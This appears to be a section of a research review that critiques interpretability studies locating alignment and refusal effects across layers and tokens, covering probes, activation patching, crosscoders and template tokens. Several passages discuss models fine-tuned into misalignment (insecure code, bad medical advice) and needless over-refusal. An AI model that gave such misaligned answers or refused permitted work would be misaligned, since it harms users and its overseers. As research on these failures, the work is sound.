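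Even with that control, the gap could reflect harm, the model's decision to refuse, or the wording of the prompts. Harmfulness and refusal can be strongest at different, neighbouring tokens, so reading only the last token may pick up refusal more than harmfulness. Wording is harder to exclude. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-token activations from three chat models, using 100 malicious prompts and 100 prompts from Alpaca. They then applied the classifiers to 100 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals. The results were much like those for malicious prompts.

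The researchers attribute this to a disrupted sense of safety in the models, which would explain the refusals. But on a hard subset of the same benchmark, the unmodified Mistral and Qwen models refused only 14.5% and 18.8% of prompts, compared with 65.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If Mistral and Qwen answer most of these prompts while a classifier still labels their activations malicious, the classifier is more likely detecting alarming vocabulary than whether the model will refuse. All three models were aligned, and there was no base model for comparison.

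### Peaks that differ from prompt to prompt

An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) report in *MENTIS* how much the peak layer varied. They compared four pairs of 32-layer models before and after preference training. Both models in each pair were meant to have had instruction tuning already, so the comparison covers only the last part of alignment training.

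Their main measure, torsion, describes how the activations in a prompt turn from one layer to the next. Let C(ℓ) hold the activations at layer ℓ, with one row per token, after subtracting the average over tokens. With T tokens,

M(ℓ) = C(ℓ)ᵀ C(ℓ + 1) / T

torsion(ℓ) = ‖ (M(ℓ) − M(ℓ)ᵀ) / 2 ‖

If the next layer only scales every activation by the same factor, M is symmetric and torsion is zero. Rotation makes M asymmetric and increases torsion. The peak is the layer where torsion rose most between the two models. The measure includes every token in the sequence, and the paper doesn't state whether the prompts carried a chat template.

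| Model pair | Average peak layer | Standard deviation over prompts | Torsion increase, safe prompts | Torsion increase, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.6 | 0.8 | 0.0059 | 0.0042 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 30.1 | 1.1 | 0.0061 | 0.0042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 13.4 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2 | 3.1 | 0.0078 | 0.0045 |

A single peak layer describes nearly all the prompts well for OLMo-2, but describes very little for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama peaks have a standard deviation of 13.4, which is larger than the 9.2 or so that would result from choosing one of the 32 layers at random for each prompt. With an average of 20.3, a spread this large is possible only if most peaks lie towards the two ends of the network. Few prompts may peak at layer 20, although the paper's main results give 20 as the peak for this pair.

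A more basic problem with the Llama result is that an appendix lists the same published model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as both members of the pair. It does the same for Mistral. A model compared with itself should show no change, and in the paper's checks such comparisons gave shifts below 0.0001. The reported shifts are much larger, so the list is probably wrong, and it is unclear which models the Llama and Mistral rows compare. For OLMo-2, the appendix lists two distinct versions.

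In all four pairs, torsion rose more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. One would expect the opposite if preference training mainly added refusals. Saha and colleagues suggest that unsafe prompts trigger fairly uniform refusals, while safe ones need broader changes for the model to stay helpful. The two sets of prompts may also differ in length or wording, which could affect a measure that covers every token. The increases are small, at most 0.008 compared with a typical torsion of 0.97 to 0.99.

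The peak layers in the table combine safe and unsafe prompts. Splitting them by safety label would be especially useful for Llama, because the spread in its peak layers could come from safe prompts peaking at one end of the network and unsafe prompts at the other.

### A direction defined on insecure code

Some studies compare a base and an aligned model on harmful material alone and treat the difference as specific to alignment. Giordani (2025) did this in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* to explain why a chat model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Giordani hypothesised that the fine-tuning had eroded earlier alignment training and restored the base model's behaviour.

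The experiment used three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model and the instruct model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The requests were ordinary programming tasks, and only the replies contained security flaws. Giordani joined the activations at the first 64 tokens of each reply into one long vector and averaged these vectors over the dataset. The "alignment direction" at each layer was

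v(ℓ) = average for the instruct model − average for the base model

Giordani measured how far each model's activations lay along this direction. In early layers, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the instruct model, but from about layer 30 it moved towards the base model. The paper doesn't describe how Giordani formatted the prompts for the base model.

This procedure will find an "alignment direction" on any inputs where the two models differ. The instruct model's average position along v exceeds the base model's by v · v / ‖v‖, which is the length of v. The direction therefore includes everything that instruction tuning changed at those tokens, such as coding style and conversational habits, along with any safety-related changes.

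Giordani also computed directions from ordinary programming tasks and factual questions. The curves were similar, and the fine-tuned model again began to diverge at around layer 30. Giordani argues that alignment affects activations on all inputs, so the erosion appears everywhere. That is possible, but the curves would look the same if the direction mostly reflected general instruction tuning. Subtracting the direction for ordinary code from the direction for insecure code would isolate what is specific to the security flaws, and the resulting curve might have a different shape.

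The output probabilities show the same lack of contrast. The instruct model gave the reference replies in every dataset, harmless or harmful, lower probabilities than the base model did. The average log-probability fell from −43 to −77 on truthful answers to factual questions, and from −171 to −235 on toxic replies. In relative terms, the fall was larger on the truthful answers.

Giordani also used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the differences between the base and instruct models at the final layer. One direction for insecure code closely resembled the main direction for toxic replies. The similarity changed sign when refusals to the same questions replaced the toxic replies. Giordani took this as further evidence that the direction governs alignment, but singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so the reversal alone carries no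 information.

### Surface cues in the prompts

Comparing harmful and benign prompts is useful only if harm is the main difference between them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers that separate the two respond to harm or to how the prompts are written. (This is a different team from the one that compared output probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B.) They trained the classifiers on last-layer activations at the last token, usually from instruct models, and do not state whether the prompts used a chat template.

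When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and datasets. A much simpler method, which counted single words and short word sequences without using a language model's internals, did nearly as well. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require recognizing harm.

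To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to remove the original phrasing. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. The correct label for both the cleaned and the paraphrased prompts is "benign".

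| Model | Original AdvBench prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama classifier labelled nearly four in five cleaned prompts as malicious, although they no longer asked for anything harmful. Paraphrasing the cleaned prompts improved its accuracy, which suggests that it had relied on AdvBench's phrasing. Part of the improvement may come from a tendency to label anything unfamiliar as benign, since another Llama classifier, trained on Alpaca and a different harmful dataset, recognised only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as malicious. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would show how much this tendency contributes. Individual words also affected the results, and classifiers raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such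 as how to kill a Python process.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were between 96.5% and 100% accurate, so the models themselves could distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. But a classifier learns whatever feature best separates its training examples, and in these datasets phrasing was enough to separate them.

The choice of layer made little difference to this problem. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, another harmful dataset, and tested on AdvBench, which they had not seen in training.

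| Model | Test | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Familiar datasets | 94.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Familiar datasets | 97.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Familiar datasets | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

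On familiar datasets, a layer map of classifier accuracy would be nearly flat, because a classifier can separate the prompts well even at the first layer. The cosine curves of the safety-layers method may separate later, because a cosine depends mostly on the largest components of an activation, while a classifier can use a small but consistent difference. The layer at which a model starts to distinguish harmful prompts therefore depends on the measure, even when the prompts and tokens are the same.

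Alignment training also made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on familiar datasets was 99.6% with the base model and 99.5% with the instruct model. On AdvBench, it was 46.7% and 41.7%. Alignment training may still have widened the margin between harmful and benign prompts, which accuracies close to 100% can't measure. But the ability to separate such prompts doesn't come from alignment training, and neither does the classifiers' reliance on phrasing.

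### Layer maps built on AdvBench and Alpaca

These results affect any layer map that uses AdvBench for its harmful prompts and Alpaca for its benign ones. As a simplification, suppose that the separation between the two sets at a given layer is the sum of a part due to harm and a part due to wording. The effect of alignment training on the separation is then

(harm in aligned − harm in base) + (wording in aligned − wording in base)

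A map of the aligned model alone includes all of the wording part. Subtracting the base model's separation removes only what training left unchanged. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, so it may well change how the model processes phrases such as "Write a tutorial on" or "How to make". If AdvBench and Alpaca use such phrases at different rates, the second bracket won't be zero, and it may peak at a different layer from the first.

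The same problem weakens Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the model still recognised harm after fine-tuning. Their classifier compared HEx-PHI with Alpaca, so it may have relied partly on phrasing. They found better evidence in the model's written reasoning. Of the harmful replies that included reasoning, 67% mentioned safety or ethical concerns before going on to help.

Causal tests offer some protection against mistaking differences in phrasing for differences in harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues also took harmless prompts from Alpaca and some of their harmful ones from AdvBench, but they tested how each candidate direction affected refusal. A direction that encoded only phrasing would probably fail that test. Maps based only on cosines, CKA or classifier accuracy don't include such a test.

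Researchers could also improve these maps by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless version and adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Comparing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a bread" keeps the phrasing fixed, so a layer that responds only to "How to make a" contributes nothing to the contrast. The two prompts still differ in topic as well as harm, so researchers would need a crossed design to vary harm, topic and phrasing independently.

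## Patching experiments across layers and tokens

Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on its activations, which distances, cosines and classifiers do not. But replacing one token's activation can point to a quite different layer than replacing every token's, even in the same model on the same prompts.

### One token or every token

Suppose an aligned 24-layer model refuses harmful requests in two steps. In layer 10, attention copies the information that a request is harmful from the request's tokens to a template token. In layer 18, attention copies it from there to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its reply. A researcher runs the model on a harmful request, replaces some activations with those from a harmless request of the same length, and checks whether the model now complies.

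| Tokens replaced | After layer 5 | After layer 14 | After layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Template token | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| Last token | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| All tokens | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Patching the request after layer 5 works because both copying steps come later and carry the harmless version forward. The same patch after layer 14 is too late because the template token already holds the harmful version. Patching the template token after layer 5 is too early because layer 10 then copies the harmful version from the unpatched request. A map made from the template token would therefore peak in the middle layers, and a map made from the last token would peak in the late layers. Neither peak shows where the model recognises harm, which in this example must happen before layer 10.

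Replacing the activations at every token works at any depth, because each layer's only input is the output of the layer below. Once all of that output comes from the harmless run, later layers receive no information about the harmful request.

The same reasoning applies to patches between two models on one input. If A is the aligned model, B the base model and L the number of layers, replacing every token's activation in B after layer ℓ gives

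output(ℓ) = B[layers ℓ + 1 to L] ( A[layers 1 to ℓ] (x) )

Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that this is the same as model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. The effect at layer ℓ is the combined effect of everything that training changed up to that depth, as used by the base model's upper layers, rather than the contribution of layer ℓ alone.

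If training had changed only layer 10 in the invented model, an all-token curve would be zero through layer 9, then jump to its full value at layer 10 and stay there, so the changed layer would appear as a step rather than a peak. Patching only the last token would have no effect until layer 18, eight layers after the changed one.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches a single model with activations from a prompt that differs only in the instruction, fits a two-level step to the resulting curves, and reports the layer where the step occurs.

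All-token patches between models also allow a simple check. When every layer comes from the donor, only the final normalisation and output layer come from the recipient, so the hybrid should behave almost exactly like the donor. Laubrock ran this check, and the opposite one with no layers exchanged, using d′, which measures how well a model's answers separate two classes of text. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's d′ was within 0.05 of the corresponding complete model's.

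### Whole-layer patches in Llama-3.2-1B

Chaudhury patched activations from the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one of its 16 layers at a time. The 80 pairs of replies came from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked one reply in each pair as better. The score for a pair was

m = log p(preferred reply) − log p(rejected reply)

and a layer's effect was the rise in m when the base model received that layer's activations from the instruct model. Chaudhury found large effects in the middle layers and little in the early and late ones, and concluded that alignment is localized.

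Chaudhury also tested whether the distance between the two models' activations could predict these gains. The distance was measured at each layer, at the final token only, and used in a LASSO regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient (−0.18).

The negative coefficient makes this weaker support than it first appears, because it means the gain was smaller on pairs where the two models differed more at layer 8. The method may also partly explain why only one layer was kept. Activations build up from layer to layer, so distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of a group of correlated predictors and drops the rest. With 80 pairs and 16 predictors, another sample might have kept layer 7 or layer 9.

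The paper also doesn't say whether the final token is the last token of the prompt or of the reply. The prompt's last token can influence every word of the reply, while the reply's last token can influence only what comes after it, which the score m leaves out. A distance measured at the reply's last token might still correlate with the gain, but it couldn't be part of the cause.

The paper also doesn't mention a chat template. Both models received the same sequences, so a difference in format between them can't explain the result. If the sequences were plain text, however, the instruct model was run outside its usual format, which may have changed how its late layers behaved. If they included a template, a whole-layer patch covered the template tokens along with the rest, so it can't show how much those tokens contributed.

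The shape of the curve is also hard to reconcile with the description of the patch. If the patch replaced the full activation at every token, patching the last layer should make the base model score almost the same as the instruct model. Late layers should therefore show nearly the whole difference between the two models, not a small effect. A peak in the middle layers would mean the patched model favours preferred replies more strongly than either original model does.

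Chaudhury also reports that patching in the opposite direction, from base to instruct, changed little. But at the last layer, the two effects should be equal in size and opposite in sign, m(A) − m(B) and m(B) − m(A). Perhaps the patches covered less than the whole layer, or the mismatch between the two models' layers produced part of the effect.

The layer 9 results add to the doubt. The average effect was 160.3 with the full patch and 161.6 when Chaudhury kept only four main directions of the instruct model's activations. If these figures are in the same units as m, with natural logarithms, the patch multiplied the odds in favour of the preferred reply by more than 10⁶⁹. Chaudhury reports that the four directions held only about 15% of the variance. Discarding the other 85% would normally damage a model's predictions badly, so the nearly unchanged effect suggests that m reflected something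 other than a clean transfer of the instruct model's behaviour.

The patches may have carried the text of the replies, because activations on a reply's tokens contain information about how that reply continues. In a separate test, activations that the instruct model produced on preferred replies raised m, and those from rejected replies lowered it. Copying activations from one reply into a run on the other would have this effect whether or not the copied reply was the better one. The paper doesn't specify which run received the activations.

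Chaudhury included two controls. Patching the base model with its own activations had almost no effect, which shows that the patching code did not itself change the score. Random noise also had almost no effect on m, but this is less reassuring because noise probably makes both replies less likely, and taking the difference between them can hide that drop.

Even a flawless curve from one pair of models would support only a claim about that pair. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers one model family and part of one dataset. When Saha and colleagues compared four pairs of 32-layer models, the average peak layer ranged from 14 to 30, and in one pair the peak varied enormously between prompts. Chaudhury also describes the instruct model's training inconsistently, as supervised fine-tuning in the text but as DPO in a figure caption. Chaudhury's results suggest that middle-layer activations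 can shift this model's preferences, but the size and exact location of the effect remain uncertain.

### Instruction and template regions in six aligned models

Leong and colleagues compared groups of tokens instead of whole layers. They took harmful requests from a public benchmark and paired each with a harmless Alpaca instruction that had the same number of tokens. The patch replaces activations position by position, so if the lengths differed, an activation from the middle of one request could replace a template token's activation in the other.

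Leong and colleagues patched value states rather than complete activations. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token, then adds up the tokens' value vectors, which hold the content it copies, in those proportions. The researchers ran each model on a harmful request and replaced the values at either the instruction tokens or the template tokens with those from the harmless request. They left out the last template token because they measured the result there, and patching it would have changed that result directly.

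To measure compliance without generating replies, they took the average final-layer activation at the last token for harmless requests and subtracted the average for harmful ones. A prompt's score m is the product of its own activation with this direction. They then put the patching effect on a common scale, called the normalized indirect effect (NIE). With signs set so that a full transfer scores 1, it is

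NIE = [ m(harmful, patched) − m(harmful) ] / [ m(harmless) − m(harmful) ]

An NIE of 0 means the patch did not change the score. In a made-up example, the score is −4 for a harmful request and 6 for its harmless partner. A patch that raises the harmful request's score to 1 has an NIE of 5/10, or 0.5.

Leong and colleagues ranked the attention heads by the effect of patching both regions together, then patched more and more of them, starting with the most important. They tested the aligned versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Patching a few heads with values from the template region raised the NIE a great deal. Patching a few heads with values from the instruction region made little difference, and in most models a clear gap between the two regions remained however many heads they patched.

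When Leong and colleagues patched the instruction region, they kept the template region's values from the harmful run. The template tokens had already received information from the harmful request in earlier layers, so the patch tested only the direct route from the request to the last token, much like the patch to the request after layer 14 in the invented model. The result is strong evidence that the last token gets its information about harm mainly through the template tokens. It doesn't show that the request matters less than the template, because the template tokens must have received that information from the request.

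The score m measures refusal only indirectly. Its direction separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with 98.7% accuracy on average across models, but topic and phrasing may contribute to that separation, as with any contrast between such sets. A patch that raises m makes the final activation look more like one from an Alpaca prompt. This resemblance usually accompanies compliance but isn't the same as compliance.

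Leong and colleagues also patched complete activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, one template token and one layer at a time. The strongest effects came from template tokens before the last one, mainly in the middle layers, as expected if those tokens pick up information in early or middle layers and pass it on later. The test shows in which layers the tokens hold the information, but not which layers first detected that the request was harmful.

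They also added a quotation mark after the request and compared a prompt about making a bomb with one about making a cake, using Gemma 2 2B. The quotation mark had substantial effects in the middle layers, much like a template token. This is only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that the model may use any token with little content that comes after the request. If so, a token's position between the request and the reply matters more than whether it belongs to the template.

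Attention weights alone would have given less consistent results. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when the request was harmful, the final token's attention to the instruction was lower by 0.05 on average, and its attention to the template was higher by 0.045. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, attention to the instruction fell by 0.178, but attention to the template rose by only 0.025. Most of the rest went to the attention sink at the first token.

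None of these experiments included a base model, so they don't show whether alignment training created this route. A base model also has to gather information at the end of a prompt to predict the next word, and it may use the last few tokens in a similar way.

### Template activations in Gemma 2 2B

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compares a base model with a chat model at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each model. For each token, the crosscoder uses both models' activations to select a few features, then rebuilds each model's activation by adding up that model's vectors for those features. A feature counts as chat-only if the length of its base-model vector is close to zero.

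Which features seem to be chat-only depends on how the crosscoder is trained to keep few features active. The usual method penalises the length of the vectors, which can shrink a base-model vector to nothing even when the base model uses the feature. This method found 3,176 chat-only features, but a check showed that 67% of them were also present in the base model. A second method, which limits the number of active features directly, found 134, and the same check found only one of them in the base model. The finding that 40% of chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens came from the second method, so it would correspond to about 54 features.

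The inputs seem to matter here too. Another team trained a crosscoder of the first kind on the same two models and the same layer, but without the chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the crosscoder trained with the template. The researchers suggest that the missing template and the smaller number of features may partly explain the difference.

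To test whether template tokens affect the output, they built a hybrid model. They ran the base model up to layer 13 and passed its activations at every token to the chat model's remaining layers, which produced the output. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid and the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. With no features restored, the KL divergence was more than three times as high on the early response tokens as over full responses. This agrees with the curves Qi and colleagues found, although it compares the chat model with a hybrid rather than the base model.

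The template test restored the chat model's activations at template tokens and kept the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.507 on the early response tokens and 0.239 over full responses. These figures mean little without the no-patch baseline, which the paper shows only as a bar in a chart. According to the text, however, restoring the more chat-specific half of the tested features cut the early KL divergence by 50%, and the template patch reduced it by as much or slightly more. The early baseline must therefore be about 1.0 or a little higher, and the other values in the first row of the table follow from the threefold ratio.

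| Activations taken from the chat model | KL on response tokens 2–10 | KL over the full response |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.0 (inferred) | At most about 0.34 (inferred) |
| Template tokens only | 0.507, so about half removed | 0.239, so about 30% removed at most |
| All crosscoder features, at every token | 78% removed | 59% removed |

The early figures cover tokens 2 to 10 of the reply and leave out the first. The model predicts the first response token from its activation at the last template token. In the template patch, that activation comes from the chat model, so the prediction is almost identical to the chat model's own and the KL divergence is close to zero. Including this token would have favoured the template patch for a trivial reason. However, without it, the test does not measure the effect of patching on the most important token for many refusals.

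Restoring the template tokens removes about half of the early difference, even though there are only a handful of them. The other half could come from the reply rather than the request, because the reply tokens in the hybrid also carry base-model activations at layer 13, and each one affects the prediction of the next token. Restoring the template tokens removes a smaller share of the difference over full responses, which fits this explanation because reply tokens greatly outnumber template tokens by then.

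The result would be easier to judge alongside a patch to the same number of other tokens, such as the last few words of the request, and the reverse patch, with chat-model activations everywhere except at the template tokens. Shares from separate patches need not add up to 100%. If the reverse patch also removed 70% of the early difference, the two sets of tokens would carry some of the same information, and saying that half of the effect sits in the template would be misleading.

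"Template tokens" here also include the markers that open the user's turn, which were not part of the template region that Leong and colleagues studied. These markers can't reflect the request, but a chat model could still use them to detect that it is in a conversation. The conversations consisted of ordinary requests, so much of the measured difference probably concerns style, formatting and the role of an assistant rather than refusal.

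The design can't produce a layer map because it uses only one layer. It also measures only part of what training changed, because the hybrid and the chat model both use the chat model's upper layers. The comparison therefore excludes any change in how those layers process the same input. The base model also received template tokens that it may never have learned to process, so part of the gap that the patch closes may come from the unfamiliar format.

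### The same pattern without a template

If alignment training acts mainly through template tokens, its effects should be less concentrated when a prompt has none. Laubrock's experiments partly test this, because they gave both versions of a model the same plain-text prompts, each with some text to judge followed by a cue for the answer. In one task, the model judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In the other, it judged whether a negated statement was true.

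Laubrock swapped activations between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Each patch covered one layer and one group of tokens, such as the text itself or everything after it. From about the middle layers onward, patching the tokens after the text transferred the effect of training, while patching the text did not. The pattern was more mixed in the lower layers. On negated statements, activations at the statement itself contributed in all four models tested, and strongly in one.

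Those prompts contained no special tokens, yet the effect was concentrated at the tokens after the text, much as it is in the template region of a chat prompt. Together with the quotation mark result in Leong and colleagues' test, this suggests that position explains a good part of the template's importance. However, neither of Laubrock's tasks involves refusal, and we can't tell from plain-text prompts what a template would have added.

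Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found stronger evidence for particular template tokens, though not for alignment training as a whole. They fine-tuned each of three already aligned models on 12 narrow tasks, then swapped keys and values between the fine-tuned and original versions. Keys help determine which tokens an attention head reads, and values are what it copies. In standard transformers, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these stored vectors, so the patch separates changes in how a model reads the prompt from changes in how it writes the reply.

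Habits such as always answering in German or refusing every request generally transferred to the original model when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values. Harmful tendencies learned from bad advice also transferred to a substantial degree. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 7.2% of its replies were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's keys and values at every token, including those in the reply, 4.8% of its replies were misaligned. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer.

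Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the shift came at a few tokens in the system message and the template, with a further jump at the last token of the prompt. Adding the user's request usually changed little. The important tokens had been the same in every training example. Training can attach a general habit to any token that is always present, which could explain the template's role regardless of its position.

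The explanation may apply less well to ordinary alignment training. The main experiments used a light form of fine-tuning that adds small adjustments to the weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to depend less on the stored keys and values. Also, a fixed token alone can trigger a habit such as refusing every request, but refusing only harmful requests requires information from the prompt.

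The evidence therefore supports the claim that template tokens pass on much of the information that shapes the start of a reply, partly because they come just before it and partly because they are always the same. This is narrower than the claim that alignment is located in the template, since in the Gemma result template tokens account for only about half of the early difference and at most a third of the difference over full responses.

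### What a successful patch can show

Replacing an activation can restore a behaviour that doesn't normally depend on it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives an example from a small transformer trained on copying tasks. Restoring the second layer's keys and values recovered the ability to copy the last item, but removing that layer's attention left it largely intact. The layer was sufficient for the task but not necessary, because the model had another way to do it.

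Patching in both directions can separate these cases. Moving activations from the trained model into the original tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, and moving the original's activations into the trained model tests whether the trained model relies on its own. Loos and Eberle trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step even when told not to. Patching the trained model's keys and values into the original transferred this behaviour, but the trained model also kept it when given the original's keys and values. A map based on one direction would have missed one of these results. The template patch in Gemma only moved activations from the chat model into the original, so it leaves open whether the chat model would lose its usual behaviour without its own template activations.

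A patch can also change the output by disrupting the model. The upper layers of a base model were trained on that model's own activations, so the aligned model's activations may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to alignment. Some studies control for this by varying the donor. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models identify the grammatical subject of a verb, patches in activations from a correct example and from an incorrect one, then subtracts the incorrect example's effect from the correct example's. The remaining effect peaked ten layers after the layer where a classifier decoded the information best in two instruct models, whereas in two base models it peaked at or near that layer. At some middle layers of the instruct models, patching from the correct example worked less well than patching from the incorrect one.

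Subtraction of this kind is harder when the two models read the same input, because crossing the models is then the experiment itself. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using two different arithmetic problems and treating a transfer between models on the same problem as the control for disruption. On 15 pairs of problems, it found no clear sign that later training had created a digit-carrying activation that a patch could isolate. Laubrock used another control, stitching the same models together on factual statements that both versions already judged alike, so that any change would have to come from the stitching. Chaudhury's experiment could have included a similar test, such as one on pairs of replies that the base and instruct models already scored equally.

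A patch can also work at a different place from where training changed the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats activation patches between models as evidence of how information flows, and looks for the source of that information by exchanging weights. In Laubrock's results on authorship, exchanging layers traced the effect of training to weights in the early layers, but from mid-depth onward the activations that carried the effect were at the tokens after the text. Using a map of those later tokens to locate where training had acted would have pointed to layers that were only passing the change along.

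## Designs that separate layer, token and input effects

Many layer maps are hard to compare because two choices changed together, such as the prompt format and the token measured. A crossed design instead measures every combination of these choices. A researcher records activations from one base model and its aligned version at every layer and in several token regions, using matched harmful and benign prompts with and without the chat template.

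This design takes relatively little compute, because one pass through a model produces the activations for every layer and token. With 100 harmful prompts, 100 benign partners, two models and two formats, it takes 800 passes. Each prompt also needs a fixed reply, and ideally the researcher would run the design once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer.

### Possible and impossible comparisons

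Some combinations can't exist, because a plain-text prompt has no template tokens.

| Token region | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the template | Cannot exist | Exists, but cannot reflect the request |
| Request | Exists | Exists |
| Template region | Cannot exist | Exists |
| First ten reply tokens | Exists | Exists |
| Rest of the reply | Exists | Exists |

An average over all available regions would cover five regions in one format and three in the other. Comparing the two formats only at request and reply tokens is safer, as is comparing the template region with other regions only in templated prompts. A plain label such as "Assistant:" serves a similar purpose to the template's header, but replacing one with the other changes both the wording and the format at once.

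Let D be the difference between the two models at one layer, in one region and format, on one kind of prompt. The design then allows these comparisons:

| Comparison, with everything else fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|
| D on harmful prompts minus D on benign prompts | How much more the models differ on harmful requests |
| D with the template minus D without it | How much the template adds to the difference between the models |
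| D in the template region minus D in the reply | How much the difference depends on token region |
| Any of these at one layer minus the same at another | Whether that dependence varies with depth |

The second comparison requires running the base model with the chat template, a run researchers often skip. Maczan, for example, tested only the other three combinations of weights and format, so the template might also have raised the rate of disclaimers in base models. Even this run can be inconclusive, because some base models can't handle the template's special tokens.

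A design can also compare more than two formats. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models on harmful requests with the full template, without its start and end markers, without its role tags, with a non-chat template, and with no template. The size of the safety loss varied considerably with the format, but no single part of the template fully accounted for it.

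### Layer, position and interaction effects

The invented two-layer example is a small crossed design with one kind of prompt and one format. Adding the averages to its table gives:

| | Template tokens | Response tokens | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| Late layer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Position average | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.2875 |

The grand mean is 0.2875. The other parts follow by subtraction:

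Layer effect: 0.325 − 0.2875 = 0.0375 for the middle layer, and −0.0375 for the late layer

Position effect: 0.45 − 0.2875 = 0.1625 for template tokens, and −0.1625 for response tokens

Interaction: 0.60 − (0.2875 + 0.0375 + 0.1625) = 0.1125 for the middle layer at template tokens

The interaction is also 0.1125 for the late layer at response tokens, and −0.1125 in the other two cells. The parts add up to the original values. For example, for the late layer at response tokens, 0.2875 − 0.0375 − 0.1625 + 0.1125 = 0.20.

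Averaging the two positions equally would give a single layer curve with values of 0.325 and 0.25, the grand mean plus or minus the layer effect. This curve would omit an interaction three times as large as the layer effect. In a table with two layers and two positions, the layer with the higher value differs between positions whenever the interaction is larger than the layer effect.

The layer effect also depends on the weights, and it would be zero if template tokens had a third of the weight. But the difference between the middle layer's leads at the two positions, 0.30 − (−0.15) = 0.45, is the same whatever the weights.

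Researchers have used similar breakdowns on the activations of single models. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each activation at a given layer into an overall average, a part for the position, a part for the text and a remainder. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures how much variation remains after accounting for the task and the current token, and finds that less remains in later layers. Researchers could apply the same breakdown to the difference between a base model's activations and an aligned model's.

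### Partly crossed studies

In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied layer, format, token position and harmfulness, though not in every combination. They used 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions with matching token counts. At each layer, they looked for directions along which the aligned model's activations varied much more than the base model's. They then measured, in standard deviations, how far apart harmful and benign prompts lay along those directions.

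Three models appear in both the plain-text and the chat-template results, always with activations from the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Largest separation, plain text | Largest separation, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | Late | Layer 1 of 32 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | Middle | Layer 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Early and late | Layer 19 of 32 |

The peak moved in all three, but the template also changed which token came last, so token position may explain some of the movement. Lee and colleagues caution that an early peak may reflect the structure of the input rather than the activity that produces a refusal. That seems likely for a peak at layer 1.

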